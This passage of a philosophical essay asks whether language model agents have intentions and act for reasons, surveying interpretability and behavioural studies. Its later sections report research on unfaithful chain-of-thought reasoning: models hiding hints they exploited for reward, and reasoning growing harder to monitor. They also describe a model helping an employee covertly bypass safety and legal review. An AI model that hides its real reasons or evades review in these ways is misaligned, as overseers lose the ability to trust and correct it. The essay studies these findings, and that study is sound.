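3. Manipulating symbols according to such relations is not understanding, as John Searle argued. Without contact with the world, as Stevan Harnad added, the symbols have only the meaning that people give them.
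4. So the model's states have only derived content.

If this is right, the delivery agent's notes are about the night train only in the way that a printed timetable is. The cancellation could then be a reason for the people who read the notes, but not for the agent. (Keshet goes on to argue that language models cannot undertake commitments or bear moral responsibility.)

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the second step with a thought experiment in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of the people. It can produce a plausible message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller argue that it cannot connect the word with a coconut because it has never encountered one.

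Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they see a gap in the argument. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see by studying the patterns those things produce, and a clever enough octopus might do the same with its messages. Researchers have found experimental evidence of something similar in networks like those behind language models. They trained some networks only on the output sequences of a process with hidden states, and the networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was.

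Many current models also process images, so the objection that a model receives only text no longer applies to them. Keshet replies that such models still rely mostly on text and often describe things that are not in the picture. But this shows only that their contact with the world is limited and unreliable, not that they have none.

A better reply to Keshet distinguishes a model's words from its activations. The word "train" gets its meaning from how people use it, whether a person or a model says it. But nobody assigned the activations in Othello-GPT to squares on a board. Training produced them, they guided the model's moves, and researchers later discovered what they stood for. The model would have played the same way if those researchers had never looked. A thermometer's display is different because the manufacturer chose the numerals and printed the scale.

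Keshet could answer that people designed the training and chose its goal, so any function the activations have still comes from us. But breeders also selected sheepdogs for human purposes, and no one thinks that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep has only borrowed content. A state can get its function from someone else's purposes without its content depending on anyone's interpretation.

The thermometer also can't correct a wrong reading. Suppose the delivery agent drops the night train because of the clerk's mistaken notice, then sees on the railway's live map that the train is at the platform, and books it again. The agent replaced a state that conflicted with later evidence and corrected its plan. We have more reason to call the earlier state a mistake than a malfunction, since the system worked as it should both times.

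This leaves Keshet's requirement that a state mean something *for the system*. He says that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he does not rule it out for machines, but it is unclear what would meet the requirement. If it concerns how the system uses the state, including whether it can act on the state and correct it, then experiments can test for it. If it concerns experience, then the argument depends on the same link between content and consciousness that Semler disputes.

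Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. Keshet objects that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, since they also care about what happens between input and output. On their view, a giant lookup table could match a person's conversation without having a mind like hers. Because Keshet's objection concerns only inputs and outputs, it does not address experiments that intervene on a model's internal states.

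His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that the learning process does not use sampling, in which the model picks each token partly at random, and that models sample only once they are in use. This is true of pre-training. But in reinforcement learning the model samples answers, and the reward for those answers changes its weights, so what it produces shapes what it later does. This does not make sampling a form of choice, and Keshet is right that randomness does not amount to authorship. But the effect of a model's outputs on its later behavior is another reason to reject the inference from next-token prediction that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

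The objection from borrowed meaning therefore doesn't show that the delivery agent has no states of its own about the train. But having such states would not be enough to act for a reason. A tracking log can record a cancellation without this leading to any action. On Davidson's account, the agent also needs a pro attitude, and on the other views, the fact or content must lead it to change its plan. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident about this further requirement. They ask whether a language model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

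## States inside language models that resemble intentions

When a delivery agent's language model processes a message about the night train, some of its activations may represent that train. To be an intention, one of these states would also have to help get the parcel onto the train. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams looks for such states in the experiments of AI researchers. He explains his argument in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, where he compares two candidates with five marks of human intention and draws heavily on Bratman:

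- **Directive function.** An intention has the job of making the world match its content. This is the direction of fit that sets it apart from a belief.
- **Range of time horizons.** People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- **Range of abstraction.** A dancer may intend an exact series of movements, while a job-seeker may only intend to find work that pays well.
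- **Commitment.** An intention settles on one option among several, and people do not usually reopen the question without a reason.
- **Role in planning.** An intention leads people to work out the means to their end, and it rules out plans that conflict with it.

Williams does not offer these marks as a definition. A state could have some of them and lack others, or have them to some degree, so there may be no simple answer to whether a model has intentions. In the abstract on his PhilPeople profile page, *Iwan Williams*, he calls the result of his comparison "mixed".

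### A vector that sets a task

If you give a language model the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by the word "up", it will probably continue with "down", although nobody has told it to produce opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) investigated how a model represents a task it has picked up from examples.

They focused on attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one word's position to another's. They ran a model on examples with scrambled answers, which gave it little information about the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They did this for every head and kept the ones with the largest effect across many tasks (ten heads in the small model GPT-J). For each task, they added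 up these heads' average outputs to get a list of numbers, which they call the task's *function vector*.

To test a vector, they added it to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network. In one test the model received a single word and no examples, and in another it received scrambled examples. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including finding opposites, naming capitals and translating into French. The average covers only words that the model got right after ten correct examples.

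| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J never completed "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x, but it did so 61 per cent of the time with the vector for opposites. The vector even made the model complete "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an opposite 53 per cent of the time.

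The same vector makes a model continue "up" with "down" and "common" with "rare", so it can't simply contain the answer, but it might still point towards a class of suitable answers. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable* on 12 tasks and six newer models, using a simpler method to extract the vectors. When Nadaf translated the vectors into the words they favoured, the lists were incoherent, even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than a direction towards its answers. This makes them more like an intention to perform a task than a guess about its result.

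### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Williams's other candidate comes from research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have produced the line word by word and selected a rhyme only at the end, or selected the last word in advance and written the line to lead up to it.

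The researchers built a substitute for the network in which many of the parts, called *features*, correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how the features affected one another. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Williams calls the "rabbit" and "habit" features *output features* because they promote a particular output instead of registering something in the input.

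Lindsey and his co-authors then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They could also make it end the line with "green", a word from another poem, but only when they intervened at the line break. When they added either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

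The rest of the line changed too. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, though it no longer rhymes.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or their method may have missed the plan. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and do not claim to know how common those mechanisms are.

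Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few examples from a model that outsiders cannot inspect. They ran a simpler experiment on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, and added it at the last word of a poem's first line. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, except for the few that were worst at rhyming.

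Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in the middle of a line prepare for its ending. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and asked the models for a new one without showing them the first line. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had already made that rhyme more likely.

### Directing the text or predicting it

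Both candidates direct what a model does in the sense that activating them causes the model to perform the task or write the word. But philosophers also use "function" in a historical sense, for the effect that explains why something is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function in this sense, because that is how hearts helped animals to survive. Williams worries that a language model's states may lack a directive function of this historical kind. One can set out his worry as follows:

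1. A state has a directive function, in the historical sense, only if training favoured it because it brought about what it represents.
2. In pre-training, the text already exists. The model predicts each token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to what the author actually wrote.
3. The model's predictions do not change this text, so pre-training can favour a state only for making predictions more accurate.
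4. So a state that owes its existence to pre-training alone has no directive function in this sense, even if it later affects what the model writes.

Pre-training can still reward looking ahead. In the online discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a member of the rhyming study's team gives the example of asking Claude what you call someone who studies the stars. Claude has to begin its answer with "An" rather than "A", which requires anticipating "astronomer". Pre-training could therefore produce a state that represents "astronomer" and affects an earlier word. But the state would serve to forecast an author's words, much as a program might forecast from old shipping records that a parcel will go by train.

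Later training differs because the model writes its own answers and the algorithm rewards the better ones. This training can therefore favour a state because of its effects. Williams suggests that some models may have states with directive functions in the historical sense, while others have states that only play a directive causal role.

Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in open models that had only had pre-training, and stronger evidence in versions with further training. The later training probably strengthened a mechanism that learning to predict text had already produced. The mechanism could still gain a new function, just as feathers may have kept animals warm before any of them could fly but now have a function in flight.

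It would be hard to settle the question by watching the model write. Suppose an experimenter changed a word halfway through the line, so that the line no longer led to "rabbit". A model that intended to end with "rabbit" should find another way to reach it, but so should a model that was predicting the words of a poet with that intention, because the poet would.

The causal sense of "function" matters more when we ask what guides the delivery agent's conduct. If a state leads the model to write a booking request and the software carries it out, the parcel gets a place on the train whatever the state's history. The historical sense matters when something goes wrong. If the parcel misses the train, the state's history helps determine whether the state was an intention that failed to achieve its object or a forecast that was inaccurate.

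Williams raises another difficulty about timing. A model processes the whole prompt before it starts to write, so the function vector may already be active while the model is processing the third pair of opposites. At that stage the vector might only describe the pattern in the prompt, and begin to direct the model's behaviour once writing starts.

A state can form while a language model processes the prompt and direct its writing later, just as a person's intention can form hours before it has any visible effect. In one model, Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme from the end of a couplet's first line to words near the end of the second. When they altered only these heads in four couplets, they reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect of changing the rhyme.

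### How far ahead and how abstract

The candidates resemble intentions fairly well in how abstract they can be. The function vector for opposites can be applied to any word that has an opposite. A planned rhyme in "-ight" is more specific, though "light", "night" and "height" would all satisfy it, and the feature for "rabbit" specifies a single word. Intentions vary similarly, since an intention to find a well-paid job is less specific than an intention to accept a particular offer.

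Williams also thinks these states cover a range of time horizons, but he leaves open how far it extends. The state for "astronomer" affects the word immediately before "astronomer", and the one for "rabbit" is active six words before the model writes "rabbit". A function vector affects whatever the model writes next, so it has no particular deadline. None of these states reaches nearly as far ahead as an intention to retire in thirty years. Even the delivery agent's plan has to last from noon until the train leaves in the evening, and the model may process thousands of words about other things in that time.

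### Plans in a grid world

Williams considers the evidence for a role in planning fairly strong, at least for output features. In the rhyming study, a representation of the required sound activated several words with that sound, much as having a goal leads a person to consider ways to achieve it. The planned word "rabbit" then activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", although a couplet needs only a short plan.

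Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for longer plans. Their agent used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to move one square at a time through a grid with walls until it reached a goal. It could handle a simple task that required a means to an end. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first and reached the goal in every trial. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it had not merely learned to favour certain directions.

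To look for plans inside the model, they recorded its activations just before it began its written reasoning and just before it gave its first move. They trained small networks to predict the agent's next ten moves from these activations. Each network predicted all ten at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its earlier predictions.

The most successful network predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent from those after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. From the earlier activations, the network got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases and the first seven in 3.8 per cent. Random guessing would get five moves right in 0.1 per cent of cases, but this is a low standard, since a path can run straight for several squares.

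Reasoning improved predictions of the first few moves but made sequences of five or more moves harder to recover. It also made the model's map of the grid harder to decode. Another set of networks identified the contents of the squares with 75 per cent accuracy before the reasoning and 60 per cent after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move. It is also possible that the longer plan was now in the written reasoning, which the model could use without keeping a copy in the recorded activations.

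Predicting five of the agent's moves doesn't show that the agent planned them. The agent could see the whole grid at every step, so it could have worked out the best move afresh each time. Its path would still be fairly predictable, and a network that could detect the goal and the walls might predict it. The agent would then resemble the delivery system that keeps selecting the night train without ever having committed to it.

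The evidence that these states cause the agent's moves is also weak. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions. Replacing every layer's activations at the positions of the grid's own symbols is close to showing the model a different grid. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link. The rhyming experiments are better causal evidence of planning, because changing one representation at one position changed a whole line.

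### Several candidates at once

Williams thinks commitment is the mark of intention that the candidates satisfy least well. A person can want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but should not intend to do both. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" are both active, and both affect what the model writes. The model then assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks one partly at random. If the model wrote the line ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with another word the rest. Williams concludes that these states *bias* the model towards an outcome without committing it to one.

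A random choice can still lead to a commitment. A dispatcher with two equally good trains can toss a coin and then be fully committed to the train it selects. The difficulty is that nothing in the model seems to correspond to the result of the toss until it has written some of the line. Each word it writes can rule out alternatives. After "His hunger was like a starving", for example, the word "habit" would make little sense.

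These words are like the porter's journey to platform 3, which gave the dispatcher a reason to stay with her pick. But she had formed her intention before she sent him, and there is no clear evidence of such an earlier decision in the model. Perhaps the state at the line break is more like deliberation than intention, since people also consider several options before they choose.

Williams allows that researchers may yet find a state that settles the matter. But he suspects the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always activate many features at once, and biasing the output may be enough for their tasks. How much this matters depends partly on why we are asking, since an agent that has to keep a van available all afternoon needs more commitment than one that writes a couplet. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", which Williams wrote with five colleagues, argues that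 the three kinds of intention that philosophers have required for making art may all arise in some AI models.

Commitment also involves keeping a goal over time. Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent gradually stops pursuing its assigned goal during a long task. A couplet is too short for drift to occur, and the grid task leaves little opportunity for it because the agent can see its goal at every step.

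Nevertheless, the grid agent could be distracted. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials. It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of trials, but 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

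In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of trials. This was acceptable, since an agent may choose arbitrarily between equally good options. The agent succeeded in 71.4 per cent of trials with the key and 75.5 per cent in matching grids without one, a small difference given about a hundred pairs of trials.

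To measure goal drift itself, an experimenter would need a task of hundreds or thousands of steps, with other things to pursue along the way. She would also have to distinguish drift from sensible revision. The delivery agent would have responded to a reason if it gave up the delivery because the recipient no longer wanted the parcel, but it would have drifted if it processed forty advertisements for cheap freight and began to collect discounts instead of delivering parcels. If a test counted every change of goal as drift, the fanatical agent in Cohen and Levesque's original definition would score best, because it gives up a goal only when the goal is achieved or impossible.

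### Plans kept in notes

A language model agent can stay committed to a plan without relying on its activations. It can write "Send the parcel by the night train" in a file at noon and load the file again at four. Maar and colleagues call planning *implicit* when the plan is in a model's hidden activations and *explicit* when it is in the model's output. The written plan avoids Williams's objection about competing candidates because it names only one train.

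Such a plan can arguably belong to the agent even though it is stored in a file. If a dispatcher writes in her diary that she will use the night train, forgets, and looks it up at four, we would still say that she had planned to use it. We would also expect her to act on the entry without deliberating again. She might follow an entry forged by a colleague too, so the fact that an agent would follow a forged note does not show that its genuine notes are not its own.

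For the note to record the agent's own intention, it should result from the agent's own evaluation of the options. It should then guide the agent's further planning, and the agent should revise it when the train is cancelled. An instruction from the owner could have many of the same effects, but it would record the owner's decision. If the agent considered the instruction and adopted it, the resulting plan could be the agent's as well, just as an employee can intend to do what her manager has asked.

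A note can also fail to commit the agent to anything. Suppose the model loads the note every hour, compares all the trains and vans again, and books whichever it ranks highest. The note then records what the agent preferred at noon but does not settle what it will do. The test with two equally good trains can show whether a note commits the agent. If the agent stays with the recorded train when an experimenter reverses the trains' order in the timetable, but switches when she also deletes the note, then the note is keeping the agent to its plan.

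On this account, the agent as a whole can be committed to a plan even if no single state inside the network is. This fits the view that the mechanism behind a plan includes whatever stores and revises it. The account also partly answers Ferreira's complaint that language models reason fluently without durable commitments, since the software around a model can supply some of that durability. The model must still treat the stored plan as settled, which the software cannot guarantee.

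### Internal states and behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this kind of research can show what mental states a model has. They discuss Williams as one example of a common method, in which researchers list the characteristic features of a belief, desire or intention, find a state inside a model, and check whether it has those features. Friedman and Duede argue that the tools for this are too fragile to support the conclusions people want to draw.

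Friedman and Duede's most detailed criticisms concern belief. Researchers often train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. But the probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts. One early probe worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. Later work overcame many such problems, though Friedman and Duede think probes are still too coarse for some distinctions.

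They give the example of *acceptance*, Bratman's term for treating something as true for practical purposes whether or not one believes it. A dispatcher may accept that tonight's train will be late, and plan for a delay, even though she believes it will probably be on time. A probe might find the same "late train" state whether she believed the train would be late or only accepted it. To tell belief from acceptance, we would change what is at stake or give her new evidence, and see what she does. If nothing depended on a parcel arriving early, she might stop planning for a delay without changing her belief about the train.

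The same problem arises for intention. A state that represents the parcel travelling by the night train could be a plan, a fallback in case the van breaks down, or a forecast of what the dispatcher will do. Friedman and Duede therefore propose starting with behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and using internal methods as part of that investigation. They compare this with neuroscience, where researchers need to study behaviour to understand what a brain is doing.

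They are answering, among others, Goldstein and Levinstein, who point out that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people but perfect access to their internal states. But having access to these states doesn't mean we understand them, and recent experiments show that reading them can mislead in both directions. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes six models whose activations represented what a user wanted to accomplish, although some of them did not act on it in their default answers. The intent was the user's, not the model's, but the result shows that information can be present in a model without guiding its output.

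Nadaf found the opposite problem with function vectors. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, a vector made the model perform the task although a standard method of reading activations did not reveal the right answer at any layer. A more powerful decoder revealed it in five of these cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried did so in the other five. Someone who relied on such readings could miss a state that can control what the model does.

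Friedman and Duede's objection is therefore strong against the claim that the grid agent had a multi-step plan, because that claim rests mainly on decoding. It is weaker against the experiments on function vectors and rhymes, because those changed the model's states and measured what it then wrote, which is evidence about behaviour. But forcing a state on a model shows only what the state can do, and the model may not normally use it that way. In the poems, the model usually ended the line with the added word "green" even though it did not rhyme, so the experiment is little evidence of whether the model would drop a word it had planned itself if it found that the word didn't fit.

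Behaviour can also be ambiguous, and internal evidence can help to explain it. When the grid agent made a bad move, it might have lost track of its goal or misrepresented the grid. Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the maps they had decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid would have been right for the decoded one. Many of these apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were.

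## Whether a model's decisions follow reasons

An experimenter can test whether a consideration affected a decision by changing that consideration, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes as it should. She can then change something irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. Suppose a delivery agent has chosen the night train over a van. The agent should switch to the van if she adds a five-hour delay to the train's timetable, but not if she only lists the van before the train. She needs both parts of the test because an agent that switched after every change would pass the first.

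In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour by language models, and an AI investigator then edits the prompt in several ways and collects new responses. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The names make no difference to the arithmetic, so the model was not responding to what determines the right answer. It seems to have followed the rule of thumb that an input called "max" is usually a maximum.

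In another case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The investigation traced this to the model's instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", though an instruction to be honest is hardly a reason to help someone act covertly.

Reading a model's internal states was no substitute for these experiments. Karvonen and his co-authors gave an AI predictor three tools for interpreting activations and asked it whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better than one that saw only the transcript. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The predictor could not use them to intervene on the model, so the result is not evidence against experiments that change activations and measure the effect.

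### Intending an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition of intention on the same idea. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car.

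The exact definition uses a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Some variables represent chance events, one represents the agent's decision, and others represent its utility, a numerical measure of how good the result is for the agent. A *setting* fixes every random factor, so a setting and the agent's policy (its mapping from observations to actions) together determine the value of every variable.

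An agent with policy π *intentionally causes* the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if the following conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y there is a set of settings. For the variables in O, these sets all contain e.
2. Among the policies that the agent could have followed instead, there is a policy π̂ such that E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_(Yπ|W)]. The left side is the expected utility of π. The right side is the expected utility of π̂ if we fix each variable in Y, in its own settings, at the value it would have had under π. (W stands for all these sets of settings.)
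3. The inequality fails if we remove any variables from Y or any settings from their sets.

Suppose the delivery agent can either book a place on the night train or do nothing. Booking subtracts 3 points from the agent's utility, and the parcel's arrival by morning adds 10. The train runs with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down. If the agent books, its parcel takes the last space, so the train is full. The expected utility of booking is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and the table compares this with doing nothing under various guarantees.

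| Guarantee if the agent does nothing | Expected utility of doing nothing | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no |
| The train is full | 0 | no |
| The parcel arrives whenever the train runs | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | yes |
| Both of these | 9 | yes, but the full train adds nothing |

The agent therefore intends the parcel to arrive but does not intend the train to be full. Condition 3 rules out the last row because guaranteeing the arrival is enough. The larger set Y allows for agents with several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax. She intends all three, though she would keep her money if she gained only one of them.

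The definition also covers means. If the parcel were on the train without a booking, doing nothing would again be worth 9, so the agent intends to get the parcel onto the train. But having the parcel on the train is worth nothing if the train breaks down, so condition 3 removes that setting. Oddly, this implies that if the train breaks down at midnight, the agent did not intentionally put the parcel on it at eight, even though it acted just as it would have otherwise.

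Ward and his co-authors define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. A system that recalculates its best action every minute could meet their definition without committing itself to anything. The reasons in their definition are also always outcomes. Their test can show that an agent is booking the train to get a parcel delivered. But to learn whether the agent would give up that goal for a good reason, an experimenter has to change what counts in favour of the delivery, for example by having the recipient say she no longer wants the parcel.

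### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can look up a trained system's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Instead of using the inequality, it compares what the agent does normally with what it does when someone guarantees the outcome. If the agent's policy changes, the agent intended the outcome, subject to the same conditions about leaving out unnecessary variables and settings. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention and keeps its policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

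They applied this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers trained one agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. It acted the same way even when it was guaranteed to get the coin, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. If the researchers had only tested levels with the coin at the far right, both agents would have seemed to be trying to get it.

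Ward and his co-authors also tested GPT-4, by now an old model. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. The model stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. The apple is a useful control because it shows that the model was not reacting to just any fruit.

The behavioural definition gave the wrong result in another test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the definition, this meant that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The user's added statement both guaranteed the outcome and mentioned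 C-4. An experimenter could separate these effects by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it.

The behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat would leave the heating off if something else guaranteed a warm room, so it behaviourally intends to warm the room. Ward and his co-authors accept this breadth, and hold that the definition is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Meeting the definition is only a first step towards responding to reasons, because a system can stop when it reaches its goal without being able to consider anything else.

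### Whether written reasoning gives the reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text reliably gave the considerations that led to the model's decision, one could find its motivating reasons by reading it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls a chain of thought *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. A chain of thought can be logically sound and still be unfaithful, just as a Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax to help her husband's company could give an excellent argument about child obesity.

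In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint influenced the answer (described in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the models were not leaving out hints to save space. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

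In a similar test, Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make its texts more faithful, but how often it describes a cue's influence depends heavily on the test.

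Young repeated Chen's experiment on 12 open models, with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a simple count of keywords, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a final answer may also omit it because the answer is short.

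*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its reasoning to support the answer each time. The answer then seems to determine the reasons, when it should follow from them.

Besides looking for reasons that a model leaves out, an experimenter can test the reasons it gives by varying the factors it called decisive, a method that *Position* (2026) describes. Suppose the delivery agent writes that it chose the van because the train would be five hours late. If it still chooses the van when the train is on time and nothing else has changed, the delay was not its reason.

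Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by altering it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning, measures the effect on what follows, and finds that how much the reasoning constrains the answer depends on how hard the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that a model may go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. Giving up one cancelled train is an easy decision for the delivery agent, so its written reasoning may have no effect on the choice. Replanning forty parcels when a storm closes the line is harder, so the reasoning is more likely to affect the new plan.

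A model's written reasoning can reveal what changed its answer and still mislead a reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from a source text they should have followed. A Claude Sonnet model usually argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. GPT-4o usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. If that argument changed Claude's answer, Claude responded to a consideration and stated it. But it was answering a different question from the one in its instructions, and someone reading only the reasoning would not notice.

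Experimenters may learn less from the written reasoning of the newest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't make the models less responsive to reasons, just as a footballer isn't less responsive because she dribbles without talking to herself. But experimenters have to rely more on changing the reasons a model is given.

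One could ask a model what would have changed its decision, rather than why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their experiments to train models to answer such questions about themselves, and the models also improved on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The researchers do not claim that the models answer by introspection. The models may have learned patterns in their own decisions from the data, as a dispatcher can learn from her record that she avoids the last train when it snows, without remembering what she was thinking each time.

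### Representing a wish and acting on it

A model may register a reason without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, users told a model about something they had made. The sentence before last showed whether they were proud of it and wanted recognition, or wanted blunt criticism. The closing words were the same in both cases, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." A probe could distinguish the two wishes almost perfectly from the activations of all six models tested. It usually succeeded even when the user only implied the wish, such as by saying the object was a birthday present for their mother or part of a portfolio.

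Three of the models often offered feedback the user had not asked for. They respected the user's wish for recognition only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 93 per cent for the other three.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity to reasons without reliable reactivity to them. But the probe shows only that the models represent what the user wants, not that they recognise it *as a reason*. The three models might fail to register that the user's wish counts against giving feedback, or they might treat it as a reason but often give feedback anyway out of strong habit.

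The researcher, Alex Kwon, also modified the models' activations by adding a direction closely related to the wish for recognition. The three models then respected that wish 85 to 98 per cent of the time. In one of them, an explicit instruction worked about as well. This is better evidence of reactivity, because the model changed its reply in response to something the user said. The added direction could also make a model withhold feedback from users who had explicitly asked for it. This effect is more like hypnosis than like a reason, because a reason to praise the birdhouse should be outweighed when its owner asks what is wrong with it.

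### Moral reasoning apart from the verdict

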